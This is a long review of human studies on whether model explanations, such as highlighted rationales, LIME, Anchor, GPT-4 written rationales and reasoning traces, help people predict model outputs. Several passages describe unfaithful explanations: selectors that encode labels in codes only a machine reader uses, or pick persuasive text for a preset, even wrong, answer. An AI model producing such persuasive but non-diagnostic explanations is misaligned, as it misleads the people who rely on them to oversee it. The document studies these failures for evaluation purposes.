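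With film reviews, people shown the five words with the classifier's highest attention weights matched its output 89% of the time and the true label 88% of the time. The gap was larger with sentence pairs. People who read rationales from Bastings and colleagues' model matched the true label in 87.5% of cases but the model's output in only 79%. For Lei and colleagues' model, the figures were 87% and 74.5%. These readers were using the words to solve the task, and they were better at that than at predicting the model's output.

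Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer to communicate the classifier's output to a simple machine reader. They barred it from selecting very common words such as "the", to rule out the most trivial codes for the label. On film reviews, it selected fewer than three words on average, and people's guesses matched the classifier's label 97% of the time but the true label only 89% of the time. Because there were only two possible labels, the higher agreement with the classifier means that people usually agreed with it on the reviews it got wrong.

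This is the best result for any machine-selected rationale in these tests, and it is about the model. But during training the explainer sometimes received the classifier's prediction as an input, so it could learn to pick words that fitted a known answer. The same method did badly on sentence pairs, where the machine reader recovered the classifier's output 93.5% of the time, while people managed 58% and were unsure about most of the items. The words still carried the label, but in a form that only the machine reader had learned to use. The gap was smaller for Lei and colleagues' model on film reviews, where people recovered its output 79% of the time and the machine reader 93.5%.

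Scores from different papers are hard to compare because small choices in the scoring make a large difference. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) tested L2X, the method that later encoded digits in the position of a single pixel. Crowd workers saw ten key words from each of 500 film reviews and matched the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly above the 83.3% reported for people who read whole reviews. Yet Shen and colleagues' readers scored only 61% with a tenth of a review, which is usually far more than ten words.

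Part of the explanation may be that *Learning to Explain* combined several people's answers for each review and left out reviews whose key words seemed neutral. *MAIRE* (2020) instead counted "can not infer" as a wrong answer. L2X was still the best of the five methods it compared on film reviews, but scored only 70%, though for a different classifier. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) used more lenient scoring and reported 90% for its own method after dropping undecided answers and every review the model had got wrong. Undecided answers should count against the score, because a rationale that leaves readers unable to decide has failed.

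### What a pass or a fail can mean

The test does catch crude codes, because readers who don't know the code will identify the correct label only about half the time from the word-counting selector's rationales or from a lone full stop.

This test doesn't detect a selector that chooses a label first and then selects plausible words to match it. If such a selector extracted "disappointed" from the review of the film about Iran, a reader would guess "negative" and be marked correct, but would be wrong about why the model made its prediction.

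*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) provides direct evidence that a selector can find persuasive text for an answer chosen in advance, even a wrong one. The study used reading-comprehension exams with four possible answers to each question. The selector was given one answer and picked the sentence from the passage most likely to convince another model of it. People saw the question, the options and that sentence. When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 31.1% of the time, compared with 15.8% when they saw no sentence. Sentences that human annotators picked for the same purpose did about as well, at 30.4%.

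Right answers were much easier to support, at 74.6% against 52.5% without a sentence, so the text does limit which answers a selector can support. The danger is again greatest with mixed reviews. One method in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) extracts both a positive rationale, "frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and a negative one, "really light body like water", from the same beer review. Readers would confidently guess opposite labels depending on which rationale they saw.

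That paper turned the problem into a test by showing crowd workers some rationales that supported the true label and some that supported the opposite one. A rationale for the opposite label counted as a success if workers chose that label. For reviews covering several qualities of a beer or hotel, workers also had to name the quality under discussion, so a selector couldn't succeed by picking out bare sentiment words. This is a harder test of whether people can tell what a rationale is meant to support, but it still can't establish whether the model based its prediction on the same evidence.

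A low score is ambiguous too, because a model may rely on text that makes no sense to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only a word or two remained. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

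People struggled to understand such fragments. Their score on reading-comprehension questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their preferences split almost evenly between the fragments and randomly shortened versions. The models had been trained on full inputs, so the fragments are not select-then-predict rationales. Still, the word "did" was enough for the model to make its prediction, so a reader who finds that fragment baffling has correctly learned that the model behaves strangely.

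Yu and colleagues ran the reverse test in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They hid the rationale, which averaged eight words, and asked people to guess a beer review's sentiment from the remaining text. If the rationale contains all the evidence, readers should do no better than 50%. Their accuracy was 63.5% when Lei and colleagues' model chose the hidden rationale and 58.0% when Yu and colleagues' own model did. Like the machine version of this check, the test exposes crude codes. It is less useful for detecting a selector that picks convenient evidence, because an honest selector with a tight word limit must also leave some evidence behind.

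Almost all of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and concern classifiers far weaker than today's language models. Current models can also extract passages, but there seems to be no published test of whether people can recover a label from them. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, extract the passages that make a document relevant to a search query, and scored these passages by their overlap with passages already marked as relevant. Llama tended to highlight too much, which raises the share of relevant text it finds. A reader test would also favor longer extracts unless it included a random baseline of equal length, because people can judge a document better when they see more of it, however the words were chosen.

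## How do controlled tests measure whether explanations help people predict a model, and what do they find?

An experiment that tests whether explanations teach people how a model behaves has to rule out other ways participants could score well. Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls that do this.

### Four controls

To avoid label leakage, people should predict the model's output on items shown without explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies explained the same items they tested people on. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, is an extreme case of leakage. It fits a simple linear model to the target model's behaviour around one input and lists the weights of the most important words. The version in this study also displayed the predicted output, which participants could copy.

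The experiment also needs a baseline without explanations, since people can learn a lot just from seeing a model's outputs. In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The difference between the two scores is the simulatability gain. Across the tests on film reviews, participants averaged 62.7% before they saw any explanation. Without that baseline, a researcher might compare a final score of 65% with the 50% expected from guessing and attribute all 15 points to the explanations.

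The test items should also contain as many of the model's mistakes as its correct predictions, so that someone who knows only the true labels matches even a 90%-accurate model on just half of them. An unbalanced test can produce a false gain as well. With two labels, and a person whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the expected agreement between them is

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

where a is the model's accuracy on the test items and h is the person's. If the model is 90% accurate, an explanation that improves the person's own judgement of reviews from 80% to 100% raises agreement from 74% to 90%. That looks like a 16-point gain in understanding the model, but the person has only become better at judging reviews. When a is 50%, the expression comes to 50% whatever the value of h.

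Finally, participants have to answer every item. Anchor, another post-hoc method, looks for rules that almost guarantee the output, such as that a review containing "bittersweet" will come out positive. Suppose the rules a participant has learned cover 5 of 20 test reviews. If the participant can skip the other 15, they may score 100%. Having to guess on those 15 brings the average to 12.5 correct answers out of 20, or 62.5%, which is a fairer measure of how much of the model's behaviour the rules explain.

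The counterfactual test uses the same approach with edited inputs. Participants saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated the task while seeing an explanation of the original prediction. The researchers chose the edits so that the output changed half the time, and checked that participants understood this.

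Everyone took the test twice, and in the forward version they looked at the examples again in between. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but practice could account for part of it because no group repeated the test without explanations.

### Results for five explanation methods

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different method and dataset, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. In the text task, participants predicted the output of a network that labels single sentences from film reviews positive or negative. In the tabular task, they predicted the output of a network that uses a short table of facts about a person to classify whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

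Besides LIME and Anchor, the study included three methods of its own. "Decision boundary" shows a series of small edits that ends in the opposite prediction. "Prototype" is a separate network that gives each input the label of its most similar learned prototype and shows the reader that prototype. "Composite" combines the other four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The last two columns divide the same responses by type of test instead of type of data.

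| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

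Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). On text, no method had a clear effect.

Even the two positive results are uncertain. If no method worked, 20 independent comparisons would produce two or more significant results about a quarter of the time. That figure is only a rough guide because these comparisons overlap, but a standard correction for 20 comparisons would require p-values below 0.0025. The intervals are also very wide, and LIME's true effect on tabular data could plausibly be anything from 2 to 20 points. The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, so only about four people were tested on each combination.

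Wide intervals make the negative results uncertain too. For LIME on text, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 10. All five methods had positive estimates in the counterfactual tests, but only two did in the forward tests. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input, and some participants said that by the forward test they struggled to remember what they had learned.

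One of the failures is relevant to rationales. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the output changed to negative. After seeing explanations, only 7 of 13 participants predicted this. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as its reason for the original prediction, which tells a reader nothing about what happens once that word has gone. LIME had given every word a tiny weight, which suggested that no edit would matter. (The edited sentence is hardly English, as the researchers acknowledge about many of their edits, so the participants also had to predict how the model would handle nonsense.)

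### Editing reviews to mislead a detector

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a design that addresses several of these problems. Participants predicted the outputs of models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task themselves, so participants could not rely much on knowing the true labels. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and was 87.8% accurate. The other was a classifier based on BERT, which was 89.8% accurate.

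Each of the 173 participants saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews to limit how much they had to remember. They first guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its original answer or changed its answer, without altering what the review said about the stay. The model's output updated as they typed, so a typical participant saw its response to about 225 different texts. This editing task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, in which people come up with the change themselves.

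During training, some groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered most according to an explanation method. For BERT, these methods included LIME and integrated gradients, which measures how the output changes as the input moves gradually from a neutral starting point to the real text. Both are local methods, which explain one prediction at a time. Arora and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT's outputs on new hotel reviews, and the two models agreed 88.2% of the time. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights, and another saw those highlights plus a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label. Nobody saw explanations during the test phase.

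| Model and explanation | Outputs predicted correctly (%) | Outputs flipped in training (%) | Outputs flipped in test (%) | Drop in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
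| BERT, weights of the linear imitation | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| BERT, weights and word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions. Their scores were about what they would have been if people had ignored the model, because someone who is 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews would agree with the BERT detector about 58% of the time. But the scores may understate learning, since they include guesses that participants made before they had seen many explanations.

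The editing results showed differences that the prediction results did not. Integrated gradients helped people flip BERT's outputs while the highlights were visible, but not in the test phase. LIME didn't help in either phase. People who had seen the word list flipped 31.6% of BERT's outputs in the test phase, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. They also remembered and used the list, which supplied 18% of the words they inserted in the test phase. The imitation's highlights without the list had a smaller effect, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

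The logistic regression result is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Arora and colleagues call the three-point difference in confidence during the test phase significant at the 5% level, but the interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

People can mislead a detector if they know which words push it towards "fake", but to predict its output for a whole review they have to weigh all the words against each other. This may be why the group with the word list was by far the best at editing but no better than the others at predicting. Their advantage came from a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across many inputs. People who saw local explanations for 20 reviews evidently did not get the same general picture.

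### Probing an answer with smaller questions

The clearest gain on a language task comes from a different kind of explanation. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) fine-tuned T5, a small language model, to answer questions that need two facts, such as who the mother of a certain company's founder is. They then asked it the component questions separately, in this case who founded the company and who that person's mother is.

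Fifty participants judged whether T5 had answered the main question correctly, using 100 questions of which it had answered half correctly. Participants were right 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and T5's answer. When they also saw the smaller questions and T5's answers to them, this rose significantly, to 63.5%. Participants did no better when they saw the smaller questions without T5's answers to them (56.6%), or when they saw both but not T5's main answer (53.1%). The benefit seems to come from comparing the answers. For example, if T5 names one woman as the founder's mother and a different woman in its main answer, the mismatch shows that it has made a mistake.

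Participants judged whether T5 was right, which is a different task from predicting its output. A person who already knew the true answer could have scored 100%, even on a balanced set. Xie and colleagues reduced this risk by withholding the source text in the condition that produced the 5.3-point gain, but the smaller answers were shown with the test items and may still have helped people work out the true answer. The gain is good evidence that the probes help people catch mistakes, but weaker evidence that they teach people how T5 behaves.

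The gain also depended on good component questions, which came from a system given hints about each task. With questions from three ordinary automatic systems, participants scored between 53.1% and 58.3%, no better than people who had seen no probes.

### Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026

Large gains still appear when studies leave out some of the controls. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built a text classifier that groups related phrases into "concepts" and predicts from how strongly each one appears. With its explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news topics. But the 24 participants saw explanations for the same items they were predicting, including how much each concept contributed to each label. In the baseline round, they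 classified the texts themselves.

The classifier was right on 80% to 90% of the sampled texts, so someone who judged every beer review correctly would have matched it at most 90% of the time. People who matched it 98.3% of the time must have followed the explanations to some of its wrong answers. This shows that the explanations communicate the classifier's output, which is different from enabling people to predict it. Cockatiel, a post-hoc method, reached 96.7% on beer reviews, a difference of one answer out of 60, since three people judged each of the 20 reviews.

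Some studies go further and invent the task to stop people from using what they already know. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to recommend food and medicine to imaginary aliens by following written rules. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used line charts, each with a peak or a dip at a random position among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI labelled the chart A for a peak and B for a dip, and a highlight marked where to look. The highlight didn't show whether the feature was a peak or a dip, so it could stay visible during the test without giving away the label.

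Each of the 200 participants made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlight sideways so it covered only part of the true position.

| Overlap with the true position | Outputs predicted correctly (%) | Named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

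People scored significantly lower with 70% overlap than with 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With 70% overlap or less, nobody scored above 75%. Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of the 51 people scored at least 80%, and many of the others stayed close to chance. Eleven of those 23 could not name the rule correctly afterwards, so either they had learned to use the highlights without understanding the AI or they couldn't put the pattern into words.

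Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't tell whether the misplaced highlights were useless or misleading. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment on image classifiers, with 1,150 participants, which suggests that misplaced highlights can mislead. One group learned from heatmaps that marked whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of what the classifier had used. These people predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no heatmaps. An explanation that helps people more than a bad one does may therefore still be no better than no explanation.

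Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, measured the memory problem that students reported in the 2020 study. They trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six measurements, and explained each network with either a decision tree or a set of weights that applied to every case. The 340 participants made some predictions with the explanation in view and others from memory. For mushrooms, people using the tree were 78.7% accurate with it in view and 63.9% accurate from memory, while people using the weights showed no significant difference. For wine, people who had learned the weights were more accurate from memory than those who had learned the tree (72.3% vs. 63.9%).

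Participants found it much harder to alter one measurement so that the network would change its answer. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. These scores may overstate how well the general public would do, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Everyone who remained saw explanations, so the study can compare the two kinds but can't show how much either one helped.

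All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards. Hong and Roth have applied the before-and-after design to current language models, using written explanations.

### Do people know which explanations help them?

Asking people whether an explanation is useful takes much less work than testing them, but people can give high ratings to explanations that barely help them predict the model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations for tabular data scored 5.10, among the highest ratings in the study, but raised prediction accuracy by only 0.33 points.

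Within the counterfactual tests, ratings did not predict whether the person would get the item right. Moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on tabular data. The researchers caution that this does not prove there is no relationship. A gain of 5 points per step, which both ranges allow, would add up to a lot over a seven-point scale.

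Xie and colleagues found a clearer mismatch. They asked people to rank four sources of smaller questions by how informative the questions and their answers were. DecompRC came last in 52.6% of the rankings, compared with 27.2% for ONUS. Yet participants judged T5's answers more accurately with DecompRC (57.7%) than with ONUS (53.1%). DecompRC produces clumsy, ungrammatical questions, which probably lowered its ranking. People's preferences did partly match helpfulness, since they ranked the most helpful source first.

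In the line-chart study, 59% of people with perfect highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those with the least accurate highlights, although their accuracy was barely above chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43). At the other levels, the correlations were mostly close to zero. People can't easily tell when an explanation is misleading, so their self-reports are least reliable in those cases.

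### From these explanations to rationales

Most of these methods give explanations that the model did not use to make its prediction. LIME, Anchor, integrated gradients and the linear imitation all describe a finished model. T5 answered the smaller questions itself but did not use those answers to answer the main question. In three systems, the explanation comes from the way the model makes its predictions: the Prototype network, the concept-based classifier and the logistic regression, which bases its predictions on its word weights.

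Self-explanatory models showed no clear advantage. People predicted the logistic regression's output correctly 54.5% of the time with highlights based on its exact weights, and 53.1% without them. The highlights were faithful, but a reader would have had to add up the weights of dozens of coloured words to work out the output.

A select-then-predict model might do better on this point, because its classifier uses only a few words and there is less to add up. But none of these experiments included one, so the comparison is indirect. An extractive rationale is also a local explanation, so readers still have to work out a general pattern from a series of examples, and the local highlights for BERT did not help people do that. Like Anchor's "bittersweet", a rationale shows words that are enough for the prediction, but not what would happen if they changed.

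A list of influential words for each label helped people manipulate BERT more than the other explanations did. Researchers could compile a similar list for a rationale model by counting which words its selector passes on most often before each output. The list might show readers how the model behaves in general, which single rationales don't, and it would make it easy to spot a selector that signals "positive" with a full stop.

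## Do written rationales from language models help people predict their answers?

Unlike a few highlighted words, a written rationale can state a general rule. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader can predict its answer about penguins without seeing another example. Chen and colleagues were the first to test whether free-text rationales help people predict a model's other answers. Their 2023 study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations out of date, but later studies have borrowed its questions, its measures or both.

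### Precision and generality

The test starts with a question, the model's answer and its explanation. Language models then write ten follow-up questions that the explanation seems likely to settle. A person reads the original material and either infers how the model will answer each follow-up or marks it as impossible to infer. The questions with an inferred answer form a set, S. For each question q in S, h(q) is the answer the person infers and o(q) is the answer the model actually gives. Chen and colleagues define two measures:

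precision = (number of questions in S where h(q) = o(q)) ÷ (number of questions in S)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of questions in S)

GPT-4's explanation of why a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca shows how precision and generality work. The follow-up about pork belly is in S but doesn't count as a match, because readers expect a "yes" and GPT-4 answers "no". If S held three other questions about pork, and GPT-4 answered all three as expected, precision would be 75%. Generality would be low, because all four questions are about pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are correct, so readers have no warning that GPT-4 won't apply the same reasoning to the next question.

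People don't always agree on whether an explanation is enough to predict a model's answer to another question. Suppose a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human by comparing their average lifespans. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to infer only what the explanation logically implies, filling any gaps with common knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model would answer "yes" when asked if pigs can use chopsticks, because people know that pigs are omnivores. Even with this rule and a qualifying exam, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

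### What is 80% precision worth?

The main results come from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. The average was 79.8%, which Chen and colleagues consider low.

The 80% accuracy may be even less impressive than it sounds, because nobody made predictions without explanations. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew all the facts and ignored the explanations would have matched the models about 76% of the time if the follow-ups were equally hard. Readers could also skip follow-ups, and they inferred an answer for only 58.7% of them. If they had guessed the rest at random, their overall accuracy would have been about 0.587 × 80% + 0.413 × 50%, or 68%.

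To check that precision could detect a bad explanation, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so it does detect a difference between the two kinds of explanation. But the normal explanations supported true answers, and the forced ones supported false answers. Readers who have just learned true facts will predict a fairly accurate model's answers better than readers who have just learned false ones. The check therefore doesn't show that precision can distinguish a faithful rationale from one that is merely true.

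Chains of thought had no clear advantage over post-hoc explanations, although Chen and colleagues had expected one. They were on average 1.2 points less precise on StrategyQA, and 1.3 points more precise on a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer. (These directions follow the paper's table; its text reverses them.) Only the StrategyQA result comes from human readers, because annotators agreed so little on the second task that GPT-4 replaced them.

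Precision was also almost unrelated to plausibility. Annotators' ratings of the explanations' factual correctness and coherence had a correlation of 0.01 with precision, compared with 0.39 with each other's ratings. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise. But noise would probably hide a modest relationship, because each explanation's precision is calculated from only about six questions.

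### Confidence rises more than accuracy

Hong and Roth added the missing baseline by first testing people without explanations. Their 28 student volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then repeated the predictions with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer in view. They had to choose "yes" or "no" every time, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

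The study used 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up. Language models wrote three kinds, and the other four each made a specific change to the original question, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
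| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Premise reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Facts added | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced | 76 | 80 |
| Quantity or degree changed | 82 | 84 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, or from just above "moderately confident" to between "confident" and "very confident" on the study's scale. They were still wrong more than a third of the time.

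The two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. Hong and Roth report 100 questions for each kind of follow-up, which would make 700 predictions in each phase and a net gain of 14 correct answers. The same people answered the same questions in both phases, so the margin of error depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. If 20% switched, the 95% margin would be about 3.3 points either way, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five. The gain would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 answers switched, for example 32 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The number that switched can't be calculated from the published averages.

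These estimates are probably too generous, because answers from the same person or about the same question are not independent. The sample may also be smaller than 700. Fifty questions with seven follow-ups each make 350, so the reported 100 per kind may count both phases, in which case the net gain is only seven answers.

The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models acting as readers. The language models gained much more than people did, and a phrase from the body of the paper, "modest and uneven", describes the human results better. As in Hase and Bansal's study, practice could also account for some of the rise in accuracy and confidence.

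### When does a stated reason carry over?

Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction, and Hong and Roth selected cases to illustrate the main patterns. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied to the follow-up question and that GPT-4 then used to answer it. In one case, GPT-4's explanation was that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant inferred that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school and used this to predict the next answer.

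When the follow-up question was similar to the original, people usually assumed GPT-4 would give the same answer. They were often right, so the explanation could not improve their predictions much.

People found it harder to predict answers when the follow-up question changed the conditions. GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Its explanation included the points that pins have specific dimensions and weights, that Oscars exist to honour acting, and that the game would damage them. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the first objection but leaves the others, and the explanation doesn't show which one was decisive. Anchor's "bittersweet" explanation had the same weakness in Hase and Bansal's study. When follow-ups reversed a premise, people did worse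 than chance even with explanations.

An explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about police officers before reading its explanation, which compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. After reading it, the participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would say police officers were in danger. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

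### Predicting longer answers

A yes-or-no prediction either matches the model's answer or doesn't, but nobody could predict a whole news summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into small pieces of information. For example, an explanation of a news summary might list "the key event" and "quotes". If a new article contains all the listed elements, the model's summary of it should too. Precision is the share of those elements that the summary contains.

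Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 for GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries with chains of thought and 0.89 with post-hoc explanations. For its answers to medical questions, where the explanations listed symptoms and recommended actions, precision was 0.51 and 0.59, respectively. The medical explanations were also less general, scoring 0.20 and 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for summaries.

The high scores for summaries may be weak evidence about the explanations. GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to describe its approach in abstract terms, without any details of the article. Most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event without reading an explanation first, and the study had no comparison condition without explanations. The annotators checked whether each element appeared in the new article and in its summary, without making predictions themselves.

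Medical advice is harder to predict because a small detail can change it. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be advised to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. The method also worked less well here, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% for summaries. Limpijankit and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the low scores, since precision rose to 1.00 when the model had access to its original explanation while writing the new answer. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the same contrast when GPT-4 Turbo did the checking. With chains of thought, Claude scored 0.93 on summaries and 0.48 on medical questions.

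### Learning the facts or learning the model

Rationales can also help people answer questions themselves, which is different from helping them predict the model's answers. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a StrategyQA question, read a model's rationale and answer again. They called a rationale "useful" if people went from a wrong answer to the right one, "not useful" if people were wrong after reading it, and "unsure" if they were right both times. Five people judged each question, and the majority answer counted.

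Across GPT-3 and two smaller models, 18% of rationales were classed as useful, 35% as not useful and 47% as unsure. GPT-3's rationales did best, with 20% useful and 26% not useful. These figures don't show whether rationales helped overall, because "not useful" covers both people who were wrong before and after reading the rationale and people who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. With GPT-3's rationales, people ended up right on 74% of questions, but their accuracy beforehand could have been anywhere from 54% to 80%.

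One of the "useful" examples shows that a rationale can help people answer correctly without helping them understand why the answer is correct. The question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The rationale dated Capone's birth to 1888 and the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but it still led people to the correct answer, "yes".

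Joshi and colleagues also tested people on new questions related to the original. Useful rationales improved their answers, while those that weren't useful often made them worse. The procedure closely resembles counterfactual simulation, except that people are scored against the correct answers rather than the model's. People could score well on this test after reading GPT-4's Casablanca rationale, because they can learn a fact from it that leads to the dataset's answer about the BLT, even though it gave people the wrong idea of what GPT-4 would answer about pork belly.

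### Can people follow a reasoning trace?

Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested models much newer than GPT-4, but used language models instead of people as the readers. The recent experiments with people measure skills other than predicting a model's answers, such as identifying the steps that mattered or judging whether the answer is right.

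Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace affect later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as depending on the deleted one. Eighty people then answered 50 multiple-choice questions, each asking which one of four sentences had this effect when deleted. Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin after the deletion.

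Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor extra time made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%).

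One question shows why the task is so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is a filler sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting it changes what the model writes next. Deleting an earlier sentence that restates the distance, which is an obvious choice, has no effect, presumably because the distance is still in the original problem.

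Levy and colleagues conclude that people misread how models use their reasoning. That is true in the sense they measured, but deleting a sentence from the reasoning can change the next sentence without changing the final answer. A reader who picks the sentence containing the distance has understood the arithmetic and might still predict the model's answer correctly. The result is a strong reason not to treat a trace as a record of cause and effect, but it is weaker evidence about whether the trace helps people predict answers.

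Readers also disagree with each other about which steps matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, including a plain chain of thought and a plan followed by its execution. Agreement on which step led most directly to the answer ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the step that supplied an important supporting fact, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.48.

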